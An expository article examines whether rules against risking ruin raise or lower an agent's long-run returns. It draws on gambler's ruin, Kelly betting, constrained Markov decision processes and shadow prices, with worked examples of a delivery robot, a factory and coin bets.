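# When survival constraints raise an agent's long-run returns, and when they lower them

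## The claim and the terms it uses

A survival constraint forbids an agent to take any action that risks ruin, whatever the action would earn. The agent may be a gambler with a bankroll, a firm with capital and debts, or a computer program that learns by trial and error. Each can be ruined, which means it reaches a state where it earns nothing more and cannot recover. Mathematicians have worked on ruin problems since 1656, when Blaise Pascal posed one to Pierre de Fermat, and gamblers, insurers and engineers have all written rules to prevent ruin.

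People disagree about how these rules affect earnings. Many people who take risks for a living believe the rules raise earnings, even though removing options seems likely to lower them. The strong form of their view is that forbidding irreversible losses raises long-run returns. They argue that an agent that survives keeps earning, while a bolder one eventually has to stop. This claim goes further than saying that survival is worth some loss of returns, because it implies that survival requires no loss and even increases returns.

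### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from investing. Warren Buffett, who ran the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, told shareholders in the letter for 2023 that the rule "never risk permanent loss of capital" would not change. The NZ Herald, which reported the letter, put Berkshire's gain since 1964 at 4.4 million per cent, against 31,233 per cent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. This is one firm's record, and much besides the rule contributed to it. In the passages that Fortune (2024) printed, Buffett expected Berkshire to do only "a bit better" than the average American corporation, with materially less risk of permanent loss, and dismissed anything more as wishful thinking. He also gave one way that caution can earn money, which is that a firm with huge sums at hand when markets seize up can buy on a large scale.

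Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, goes further in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he says that Buffett and the bank Goldman Sachs want zero risk of ruin and won't accept even a small one. His evidence is that the bank has lasted 149 years, about 130 of them as a partnership whose owners had unlimited liability. Zero is hard to take literally for any business that lends or trades, and Taleb mentions that Goldman Sachs needed a bailout in 2009.

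*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) starts from a gambler who has an edge and wants the highest expected wealth. That gambler should stake everything on every bet, but will then almost surely go broke. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, the chance of surviving ten of them is 0.6%. Making the smallest allowed bet every time minimises the risk of ruin, but it also minimises the expected gain, so Thorp finds this policy unattractive too. He prefers Kelly betting, which falls between the two and stakes the share of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest.

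Ergodicity economists, led by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory, judge a gamble by what happens to one agent over time instead of by the average over many agents. Luca Dellanna has turned this idea into advice. *Ergodicity*, Novel Investor's notes on Dellanna's book, summarizes it as the view that survival matters more than performance for long-term success. In an interview with MOI Global (2024), Dellanna proposed testing a winner's strategy by imagining that 100 people follow it and counting how many win. If fewer than 100 do, one person with one life cannot rely on it. The test guards well against copying lucky survivors, but hardly any strategy in an uncertain world would pass it. "The Risk-Return Trade-Off Is Phony", an opinion essay in the *New York Times*, makes the strong form of the claim. The trading blog Price Action Lab answered that the trade-off is "real and structural".

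People who build safe learning systems face the same question in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an AI agent that stops, and collects no further reward, once its budget hits zero. The paper calls this a "survival constraint", using the term for a fact about the agent's world. The term can also mean a rule that a designer, an owner or the agent itself imposes in addition to that fact.

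### Ruin, return and the horizon

Ruin is a state in which the agent can earn nothing more and from which it cannot return. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the examples of a gambler who has lost a whole fortune and so cannot rejoin the game, and of an extinct species. An irreversible loss is any loss that no later action can make good, and ruin is the extreme case. A firm that permanently loses its licence to trade in one country has suffered an irreversible loss but not ruin, because it can still trade elsewhere. A gambler who loses half a bankroll has suffered neither, since later wins can restore it. Buffett's "permanent loss of capital" is therefore broader than bankruptcy.

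A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, such as "stake one unit as long as you have one". The return is what the agent gains over the whole period, and it depends on how it is measured. For example, suppose a gambler starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin twice, and each head raises wealth by half while each tail halves it. The gambler ends with 225, 75, 75 or 25, all equally likely. The mean is 100 and the median is 75. The growth rate, which is the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth, is about −0.14. A rule against this gamble would therefore make no difference to the mean but would raise the median and the growth rate.

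The horizon is the number of rounds over which returns count. Ruin matters less when the horizon is short, because the agent has fewer future earnings to lose.

The standard model that combines these elements is the Markov decision process. In each round, the agent is in some state (for a gambler, the size of the bankroll) and chooses an action (the stake). Chance then determines a reward and the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Some states are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one never leaves. A bankroll of zero is ruin for the gambler because it is absorbing and gives no reward.

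Many of these models also discount, which means they count later rewards for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. To an agent that maximises its expected total reward, this is the same as a 1% chance each round that the game ends. The discount factor therefore determines how much an agent loses if it is ruined. Suppose an agent earns one unit a round for as long as it survives. At a factor of 0.99, its earnings from the next round onwards are worth 99 units today, and a 1% risk of losing them lowers its expected return by about one unit. At a factor of 0.9, they are worth nine units, and the agent will take the same risk to gain about a tenth of a unit.

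### Constraints, penalties and limits

There are several ways to specify that an agent should avoid ruin, and they lead to different behaviour. A hard constraint is a rule that no reward can outweigh. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Suppose an action brings 50 extra units of reward and carries a 1% chance of ruin. If the penalty for ruin is 1,000 units, the expected penalty is 10 units, and the agent takes the action. The penalty would have to exceed 5,000 units to stop it, and a penalty just above that would fail if the extra reward rose to 500 units. Under a hard constraint, the agent refuses the action however large the reward.

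A limit on the probability of ruin lets an agent take some risk, up to a set total. If the limit is 5% over the whole horizon, the agent may take a 1% risk five times, for a total of 4.9%, but a sixth time would bring the total to 5.9%. Most workable survival constraints have this form, because nearly every action carries a tiny chance of disaster, and an agent that had to avoid all such risk could do almost nothing.

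Taleb and colleagues argue for the strictest version. They reason that harm from ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can balance it. A technical weakness of this argument is that it cannot rank a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin below a one-in-two risk, because both are infinitely bad. The paper avoids this problem by treating some risks, such as the ordinary variations of nature, as practically zero. It also limits the ban to harm that could spread through a whole society or the living world, and leaves individuals free to risk their own ruin. Investors and bettors who apply the argument to their own accounts are therefore extending it beyond its intended scope. Losing a bankroll is a finite harm, because the bankroll has a finite value and so does the income it would have earned, if that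 income is discounted or counted over a finite horizon.

Sometimes an agent needs no separate survival rule because its ordinary reward already favours survival. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small test of this on a simulated body driven by muscles. The usual reward gives one unit per step, minus a penalty for effort, so a body that lasts longer collects more. When the researchers removed the penalty and had the learner pursue survival alone, survival did not improve. The two versions had survival rates of 0.69 and 0.68, a difference within the margin of error. The survival-only learner also used more muscle effort and exceeded its operating limits by more. The test covers only one simulated body and does not establish that 0.69 is the highest achievable survival rate.

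### How small risks compound

Much of the strong claim's appeal comes from arithmetic that most people find surprising. If each round carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is 60.5% for 50 rounds, 36.6% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. An agent that wants no more than a 1% risk over 100 rounds has to keep the risk in each round to about one in ten thousand.

Survival doesn't need to rank above expected return if the expected return counts the future earnings that ruin would wipe out. On a web page about investing, NYCIF uses the figures above to argue that survival is "mathematically prior" to expected return, since ruin may come before the expected gains. The figures are right, but the calculation leaves out those future earnings, so a bet can have a positive expected value and still be a bad bet. When they are included, the expected return over 100 rounds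 already reflects the risk of ruin. An agent can also survive simply by never betting, but then it earns nothing.

Taleb and colleagues state the rule that whoever keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin "will eventually go bust with probability 1". This is true if the risk stays the same each round, but not if it shrinks fast enough. For example, an agent whose risk starts at 1% and halves each round has a total risk of ruin below 2%, however long it plays.

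### Gambler's ruin

A gambler with an edge is in that better position, because winnings build up a cushion. In the classic problem, a gambler starts with *k* units and bets one unit at a time at even money, winning each bet with probability *p* and losing it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The problem is to find the chance that the gambler ever loses all *k* units.

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, first gives the gambler a target of *N* units, at which play stops. Write P(*k*) for the chance of reaching the target before zero. After one bet the gambler has either one unit more or one unit less, so

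P(*k*) = *p* · P(*k* + 1) + *q* · P(*k* − 1).

Since *p* and *q* add up to one, this rearranges to

P(*k* + 1) − P(*k*) = (*q*/*p*) · [P(*k*) − P(*k* − 1)].

In words, each extra unit of starting money adds *q*/*p* times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it did. The chance is 0 for a gambler who starts with nothing and 1 for a gambler who starts at the target. Adding up the steps between those two ends gives

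P(*k*) = [1 − (*q*/*p*)^*k*] / [1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*].

Now let the target recede without limit. If *p* is above one half, *q*/*p* is below one, the term with *N* vanishes, and the chance of never going broke is 1 − (*q*/*p*)^*k*. The chance of ever losing all *k* units is therefore

((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*.

If *p* is one half or less, ruin is certain. The same formula applies to an insurer that earns one unit a day and pays a claim of two units on some days, with its reserve in place of the bankroll.

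With *p* = 0.6 the ratio is two thirds, so each further unit in reserve cuts the risk of ruin by a third. A gambler with ten units has a 1.7% chance of ever going broke, and one with 18 units has less than a 0.1% chance. If the gambler with ten units instead stakes five at a time at the same odds, two net losses are enough for ruin, so *k* is 2 and the chance of ruin rises to 44%.

A ban on five-unit stakes lowers the gambler's mean return. The gambler gains on average a fifth of the stake per bet, which is 0.2 units on a one-unit stake and one unit on a five-unit stake. Over a long horizon, and counting the gamblers who go broke, small stakes bring in about 0.20 units per round and large stakes about 0.56. The ban therefore makes going broke much less likely but removes nearly two thirds of the mean gain. Large stakes also have the higher median over a long horizon, because more than half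 of the gamblers who make them never go broke.

### Reaching zero and shrinking towards it

These gamblers stake a fixed number of units. A gambler who instead always stakes a fixed share of current wealth, short of all of it, can never reach zero, because every loss leaves something behind. Thorp points out that ruin in the strict sense is then impossible, and gives the word a second meaning, in which the probability that wealth falls below any given positive level, however small, tends to one. Both meanings are common. Strict ruin happens at a definite moment and ends the game, while shrinking towards zero goes on forever and never rules out recovery.

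Suppose the gambler with ten units and a 60% chance of winning stakes half of current wealth each time. The first bet is still five units. The growth rate is 0.6 · log 1.5 + 0.4 · log 0.5, or about −0.034 per round. After 100 rounds with the typical 60 wins and 40 losses, the ten units shrink to a third of a unit, although the expected value rises by 10% every round.

A rule that forbids only ruin in the strict sense would allow this policy, because wealth under it never reaches zero if money is perfectly divisible. In practice, casinos and markets set a minimum bet, and a gambler whose wealth keeps shrinking will eventually be unable to place it. To guard against this danger earlier, a survival constraint must cap the share of wealth at stake or set the forbidden level above zero.

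## Why a constraint cannot help an agent that already chooses best

Every survival constraint protects an agent by removing options, as a cap on stakes does for a gambler. Removing options cannot improve the results of an agent that would have picked the best one anyway. If a constraint does raise returns, either the agent was choosing badly or the constraint changed something in the agent's surroundings.

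### The proof

Let Π be the set of all policies open to the agent, and let C be the part of Π that the constraint allows. Write V(π) for the return of a policy π, measured as a mean, a median, a growth rate or in any other fixed way. Suppose π* is a best policy in Π, so that

V(π) ≤ V(π*) for every π in Π.

Every policy in C also belongs to Π, so the return of the best policy in C is at most V(π*). The best possible return stays the same if π* or an equally good policy obeys the constraint, and falls otherwise.

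An agent that chooses best therefore needs no rule to make it careful when caution raises its returns. A firm that earns most by holding a large cash reserve will hold one without being required to. Specialists treat the result as routine, and Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, mention only in passing that relaxing a constraint never reduces the optimal value.

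The proof assumes that the agent chooses by the same measure of returns used to judge the constraint. An agent that chooses best by the mean can still do badly by the median, as with the earlier coin gamble, and a ban may then raise the median. The proof also assumes that each policy earns the same whether or not the constraint exists. The one real exception is when other people react to the constraint, for example when a bank lends at a lower rate to a firm that has bound itself not to gamble.

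### What a constraint gains and what it costs

Most agents don't choose best, and a constraint can help them. Whether it does depends on four returns. Let V* be the best return possible without the constraint and V*c the best possible with it. Let R be what the agent actually earns without the constraint and Rc what it actually earns with it. Then

Rc − R = (V* − R) − (V* − V*c) − (V*c − Rc).

The left side is the gain from the constraint. On the right, V* − R is the agent's shortfall, the return it loses through bad choices when unconstrained. V* − V*c is how much the constraint lowers the best achievable return. V*c − Rc is the agent's remaining error, the return it still loses through bad choices among the policies the constraint allows. The equation holds for any agent because V* and V*c cancel. A constraint raises the return only if the shortfall is larger than the reduction in the best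 achievable return and the remaining error combined, neither of which can be negative.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a factory that decides each day how much to make and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Without limits, the best policy earns 273.0, and a learning program earned 257.8, a shortfall of 15.2. A carbon budget then cut permitted emissions to 30% of what the best unlimited policy emits. This lowered the best possible return by 86.6, to 186.4. A learner that had to respect the budget earned 178.4, which is 8.0 below the new best and 79.4 below what the unlimited learner earned. (The simulation stopped counting after 100 days, so one or two per cent of each learner's apparent loss may come from the measurement.) A carbon budget is meant to benefit people outside the factory, so it would not be expected to raise profits, but the example shows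 how little a constraint can correct in an agent that was already doing fairly well.

A large shortfall can have several causes. The agent may pursue the wrong objective or look ahead over too short a horizon, like a manager who maximises this year's profit for owners who will hold their shares for decades. Its beliefs may be wrong, so that it mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one. It may not have finished learning. Or it may know everything relevant and still fail to find the best policy because there are too many policies to search.

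A crude ban has its clearest effect when the cause is unfinished learning. The survey describes learners that work only from a fixed record of someone else's past decisions. Such a learner has to guess the value of actions missing from the record. It then picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often one it has overrated, and the errors build up over later rounds. In 2019 Fujimoto and colleagues found that standard algorithms trained this way did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the record. One remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, forbids every action that the earlier policy rarely took. The ban removes many of the overrated actions, but it also prevents the learner from discovering a good action that nobody tried.

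To help, a constraint also has to match the agent's particular fault. A manager who cares only about this year's profit can still skip maintenance after being barred from borrowing heavily. The short horizon remains, and any long-run returns lost to it under the new rules count as remaining error.

### The delivery robot

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a survival constraint seems to beat the pursuit of expected value. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a trip earns 90 points if completed, but it passes through a crowd where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route avoids the crowd and takes 20 steps, so a trip earns 80 points. The direct route looks better because it averages 89.1 points a trip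 even with the 1% risk included. But a robot that always takes it will almost surely end up destroyed, while a robot that takes the safe route can go on earning indefinitely.

The expected value over many trips already takes this into account. The robot completes its *i*-th direct trip with probability 0.99^*i*, so over *n* trips the direct route earns on average

90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^*n*) = 8,910 · (1 − 0.99^*n*).

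The safe route earns 80*n* points over *n* trips. At 22 trips the direct route is ahead, with about 1,767 points to 1,760. At 23 trips the safe route leads by 1,840 to about 1,839, and its lead keeps growing after that because the direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points. A robot that has to settle on one of the two routes, and maximises expected return over 23 or more trips, will therefore take the safe one without any constraint.

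Taking the direct route now gains 9.1 points on average but loses an average of 1% of all future earnings, so it is worthwhile only when those earnings are below 910 points. With 100 trips to make, the best policy is to take the safe route 89 times and the direct route for the last 11, which earns 8,053 points on average. A robot that looks only one trip ahead takes the direct route every time and averages 5,649, which is 2,404 points less. Banning the direct route guarantees 8,000 points. The ban lowers the best possible average by about 53 points, but it also prevents all of the short-sighted robot's mistakes, so that robot gains 2,351. A robot that already plans properly has no mistakes to prevent, so it loses about 53 points.

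Wrong beliefs can lower an agent's returns as much as a short horizon can. Suppose the robot plans over all 100 trips but estimates the risk at 0.1% when it is actually 1%. The direct route then looks best on every trip, so the robot again averages 5,649 points, and banning that route again raises its average by 2,351. However, the person who imposes the ban can also be wrong. If the true risk is 0.1%, the direct route averages 8,560 points over 100 trips, and the ban lowers that average by 560.

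The result is similar for a robot that has no fixed end to its work and discounts future points by a factor γ per trip. The direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) points and the safe route 80/(1 − γ), so the safe route is worth more when γ is above about 0.919. At γ = 0.99, the safe route is worth 8,000 points and the direct route 4,477, so a robot that picks the better route loses nothing from the ban. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is slightly better, with 817 points against 800, and the ban lowers the robot's return by 17.

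These comparisons give both routes the same number of trips, although a direct trip takes half the time. If the robot can use the time it saves for more deliveries, the direct route looks much better. In 1,000 time steps it can attempt 100 direct trips, for an average of 5,649 points, or make 50 safe ones for 4,000. The safe route catches up only after about 1,900 steps, enough for 190 direct trips or 95 safe ones. If the owner will scrap the robot before then, banning the direct route lowers the expected return. Whether the ban helps depends on how long the robot will work and whether it can fill the time it saves.

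Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce their case against maximising expected value, but they correctly describe its mistake as a focus on short-term averages. The robot goes wrong because it considers only the short term, not because it maximises expected value. Their next example, a repeated bet on a coin, is harder because staking everything does maximise expected value over the whole horizon. The dispute there is about what the agent should maximise.

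### Putting a price on safety

It is easy to see how much a ban lowers the robot's return. For larger problems, the standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which assigns every action a cost as well as a reward. The solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. For a survival constraint, the cost of each action can be its chance of causing ruin, which makes the expected total cost equal to the probability of ruin.

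Comparing policies one by one is hopeless in all but tiny problems. The simulated factory has only 18 states and eight actions, yet there are about 18 quadrillion ways to assign an action to each state. The standard solution, which the survey credits to the mathematician Eitan Altman, is to choose frequencies in place of policies. Let ν(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*, with later rounds discounted. These frequencies have to be consistent with one another, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else:

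Σₐ ν(*s*, *a*) = μ(*s*) + γ · Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) · ν(*s*′, *a*′).

Here μ(*s*) is the chance of starting in *s*, P is the chance of moving to *s* from *s*′ after action *a*′, and the second sum runs over all *s*′ and *a*′. The total reward and the total cost are both weighted sums of the frequencies, so the task is a linear programme, which means maximising one weighted sum while keeping others within bounds. For the factory it has only 144 unknowns. In each state, the policy then takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

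The robot's version fits on one line. Take a discount factor of 0.9, which can stand for a 10% chance after each trip that the job ends. Let *x* be the expected number of direct trips and *y* the expected number of safe ones. Every trip is either the first or follows a trip that the robot survived, so *x* + *y* = 1 + 0.9 · (0.99*x* + *y*), which simplifies to *y* = 10 − 1.09*x*. The expected return is

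89.1*x* + 80*y* = 800 + 1.9*x*,

and the probability of destruction before the job ends is 0.01*x*. With no limit on risk, the robot always takes the direct route, which means *x* is 9.17, the return is 817 and the risk is 9.2%. A limit of 5% holds *x* to 5 and the return to 809.5. A limit of zero leaves 800.

Each percentage point of permitted risk is therefore worth 1.9 points, or 190 points per unit of probability. This figure is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and economists also call it a shadow price. The name comes from the Lagrangian, a formula that replaces the limit with a charge. It takes the expected return and subtracts a multiplier λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit:

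L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ · (cost of π − limit).

For each λ, we find the policy with the highest L, then pick the λ that makes this highest value as small as possible. That λ is the rate at which the best return would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, worked out this approach for models with countably many states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the best return is the same under the penalty as under the limit, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare.

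They also showed that the best return is a concave function of the limit, so each further tightening lowers the return by at least as much as the one before. The factory fits this pattern. Its budget cut emissions by about 73 tons and reduced its return by 86.6, an average of 1.18 per ton, while the last ton cut reduced it by 1.20. A learner that adjusted its own multiplier as it learned settled at 1.40, which was somewhat too high, so it emitted less than allowed.

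*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a fixed multiplier, requiring a minimum probability of survival amounts to adding a constant bonus for every round the agent survives. For the robot at a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 19 points per completed trip makes the two routes equally good.

A charge alone does not always produce the behaviour that a limit requires. The robot always takes the direct route, with a 9.2% risk, if the charge is below 190 points per unit of risk, and never takes it if the charge is higher. To use exactly its 5% allowance, it has to choose at random, taking the direct route on about 52% of trips. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows more generally that an agent with *M* limits needs at most *M* more actions than a policy that never randomises. Randomising can raise returns considerably.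 In another of the survey's examples, an operator may replace engines only up to a set average rate. The best fixed rule within that limit is never to replace one, which earns 3.45, while replacing a worn engine 41% of the time earns 4.67.

In an ordinary decision process, the best action depends only on the present state. With a limit on expected cost, the best policy also depends on where the agent started, as Tercan and Ozay stress. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may even break Bellman's principle, by which the rest of a best plan is itself best from any point the agent reaches. For example, an agent can be reckless in one situation because it expects to be careful enough in others to keep the average cost within the limit. Limits that apply to each history avoid this problem and are closer to what most people mean by a survival rule.

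### When the limit is zero

The robot's safe route carries no risk, so even a limit of zero leaves it something useful to do, but few real actions are risk-free. Suppose the safe route carries a risk of one in 100,000 per trip, and the robot is perfectly safe only when parked. A zero-risk rule then forbids both routes, so the robot stays parked and forgoes the whole return, about 8,050 points over 100 trips. Raising the limit to 0.1% recovers almost all of that, because the robot can take the safe route every time and earn nearly 8,000 points. Raising it again to about 11% permits the 11 direct trips at the end, which add only about 50 points.

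*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a general upper bound on the multiplier. The bound is inversely proportional to the slack, the margin by which some available policy stays below the risk limit, so it goes to infinity as the slack shrinks towards zero. The multiplier itself need not rise, and for the original robot it stays at 190 all the way down to zero risk. But the bound does not rule out a very large multiplier when the limit is close to the lowest risk that any policy can achieve.

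If the parked robot could also catch fire, no policy would satisfy the rule. Engineers often write a zero-risk rule as an infinite penalty on forbidden states. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that a solution then exists only for starting states from which some policy stays within bounds no matter what random events occur. From any other state, every action has an infinite expected penalty, so the agent cannot rank its options. Taleb's argument from infinite harm has the same weakness.

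The forbidden region also tends to spread. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) works backwards from the unsafe states. If every action in a state might lead to an unsafe state, that state is unsafe too, and the same test applies to the states before it. The test ignores how likely each move is, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident counts as much as a probable one. If the starting state ends up in the unsafe set, no policy satisfies the constraint. Rules that delete dangerous actions have the same problem, because they can leave a state with no actions at all. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls these "empty states".

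A learning program that adjusts a multiplier raises it whenever the cost exceeds the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that if no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows forever. The reward then has less and less influence on the program's decisions, and the program does not report that its task is impossible.

Many methods avoid these difficulties by assuming that the agent knows a safe fallback. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) defends this assumption by arguing that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Without an assumption of this kind, no learner can both stay within its limits throughout with high probability and bring its average regret down to zero. A delivery robot can safely park, but an aircraft in flight or a firm with wages due has no comparable fallback.

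A rule can also fail because it doesn't check far enough ahead. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a car that must brake for an obstacle under a rule that checks only the next step. The rule allows the car to keep its speed until it is too late to avoid a collision. To prevent the collision, the rule has to make the car slow down earlier, which means giving up speed even when the next step is safe.

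## Growth-optimal betting and limits on stakes

When a bettor knows the odds, a short formula gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest, so it is possible to calculate how much a cap on stakes helps or hurts a particular bettor. For example, a bettor can toss a fair coin as often as they like and chooses what fraction *f* of current wealth to stake. Heads adds 50% of the stake to the bettor's wealth and tails subtracts 40% of the stake, so the average gain is 5% of the stake per toss.

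### The Kelly fraction

Take any bet that wins *b* per unit staked with probability *p* and loses *a* per unit with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + *bf*, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *af*. After *n* rounds with *W* wins and *L* losses, the growth rate so far is

(*W*/*n*) · log(1 + *bf*) + (*L*/*n*) · log(1 − *af*).

Over a long series of independent bets, the share of wins settles at *p* and the share of losses at *q*, so the growth rate settles at

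*g*(*f*) = *p* · log(1 + *bf*) + *q* · log(1 − *af*).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. A bettor who maximises expected log wealth one round at a time therefore also maximises long-run growth. The slope of *g* is

*pb*/(1 + *bf*) − *qa*/(1 − *af*),

which starts above zero if the bet is favourable and falls steadily as *f* rises. The growth rate peaks where the slope reaches zero, at the Kelly fraction:

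*f*\* = (*pb* − *qa*)/(*ab*).

Thorp argues that the formula should include *a* because an investor who buys on credit can lose more than the stake. For the coin, the fraction is 0.05/0.2, so the bettor should stake a quarter of current wealth.

At that stake the growth rate is 0.62% per round, and the bettor's typical wealth doubles about every 112 rounds. Staking more than the Kelly fraction, which gamblers call overbetting, slows growth, and a large enough stake makes it negative. If the stake is half of wealth, a head multiplies wealth by 1.25 and a tail by 0.8, so the two cancel and the growth rate is zero. A bettor who stakes everything turns 100 into 90 after one head and one tail. The growth rate is then −5.3% per round, even though the average gain on each toss is 5%.

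Growth is zero when the bettor stakes half. If the bettor always stakes less than that, wealth almost surely rises above any given level and eventually stays above it, while always staking more shrinks wealth towards zero. At exactly half, Thorp notes, wealth swings forever between values close to zero and values above any limit.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

The formula came from a problem in telephone engineering. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bookmakers still accept bets at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double the money each time, but if it sometimes makes mistakes, staking everything eventually leaves the gambler broke. Kelly found that the best fraction to stake is the chance a message is right minus the chance it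 is wrong. The resulting growth rate, in logarithms to base two, equals the rate at which the wire carries information in Claude Shannon's communication theory. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20%, and capital grows by about 2% per game.

Kelly proved that in an endless series of independent bets, a gambler using this fraction will almost surely get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The result requires that the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the size of the stakes. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should stake the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected gain, because his winnings add up rather than compound. Kelly also accepted that if play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler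 values a fortune and fears being broke.

This proof left out rivals who change their stakes as they go. Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* allowed rivals to use any rule, including one that depends on past results. The proofs assume that the same favourable game repeats independently, that it has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities, and that money is infinitely divisible.

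Breiman's results depend on how far a rival's expected log growth falls short of the maximum in each round. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. If their sum is finite, the rival falls behind by only a finite factor. Breiman also proved that Kelly betting has the shortest expected time to reach a very distant target. As the target gets more distant, a rival's extra expected time approaches the sum of the shortfalls divided by the maximum growth rate. For example, a bettor who stakes everything on the coin for ten rounds and then switches to Kelly betting will reach a distant target about 95 rounds late on average. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the results of Kelly and Breiman to any random payoffs that have an expected value.

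The long run in these theorems can be very long. After 100 tosses, a bettor who stakes 25% has only a 62% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%. It takes about 2,400 tosses for that chance to reach 95%. A bettor with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed target can also improve on the Kelly rule's chance of reaching that target. Breiman worked out the best rule for this goal with an even-money coin, and its advantage over the Kelly rule vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

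### Survival without a survival rule

A Kelly bettor, who maximises expected log wealth, never makes a bet that could lose everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of total loss makes expected log wealth minus infinity, which is worse than not betting. A rule against total loss therefore has no effect on this bettor. With this coin, tails loses only 40% of the stake, so the bettor could lose everything on one toss only by borrowing to stake at least 2.5 times current wealth. According to Thorp, if there is a minimum bet, the chance of strict ruin is negligible when that minimum is small compared with the starting capital.

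The same objective can lead a gambler to buy insurance. Kelly showed that when a racetrack keeps part of the money bet, the growth-optimal gambler may back some horses that lose money on average. Suppose one horse has a 50% chance of winning and pays back 2.5 times the stake, and another has a 30% chance and pays back three times the stake. Bets on the second horse lose 10% on average. The growth-optimal gambler still bets 5% of wealth on it, along with 20% on the first horse, because the second bet can pay when the first fails. The growth rate is then 2.24% per race. A rule against bets with a negative expected gain would lower it to 2.04%.

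A betting rule that avoids total loss can still allow enormous losses. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, give the example of an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, for which the Kelly fraction is 98%. A bettor who stakes that much has a 1% chance of being left with 2% of their wealth. They also describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction was 97.5%, but Pabrai invested 10% of his wealth. Ziemba (2016) lists such large bets among the bad properties of Kelly betting, and its high median outcome among the good ones.

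### The same cap on two bettors

Suppose two people bet on the coin. One stakes the Kelly fraction, and the other always stakes as much as the rules allow, which is everything if there is no cap. A cap of 25% raises the second bettor's growth rate from −5.3% to 0.62% and doesn't change the first bettor's.

A cap of 10% lowers the Kelly bettor's growth rate from 0.62% to 0.40%, so typical wealth takes 174 rounds to double instead of 112. The same cap raises the all-in bettor's growth rate from −5.3% to 0.40%. In the terms of the earlier equation, the cap lowers the best achievable growth by only 0.2 percentage points. The all-in bettor gains overall because the cap also removes a shortfall of 5.9 points, while the Kelly bettor had no shortfall to remove.

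Even a complete ban on betting would raise the all-in bettor's growth rate, from −5.3% to zero. A cap on stakes makes the growth rate positive only if the cap is below 50%. With a cap of 60%, the growth rate is −0.6%, so the bettor's wealth still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

These comparisons all use the growth rate. The table adds other measures for five fixed stakes and shows wealth as a multiple of its starting level.

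| Share staked | Growth per round | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 40% | 0.40% | 7.2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 50% | 0 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.3% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

The 25% cap turns the all-in bettor's median result from a loss of more than 99% into a gain of nearly 90%, but it cuts the mean return by 97%. The mean is so high without a cap because a few bettors become extremely rich. Fewer than two bettors in a thousand throw at least 65 heads in 100 tosses, but they account for more than nine tenths of the uncapped mean.

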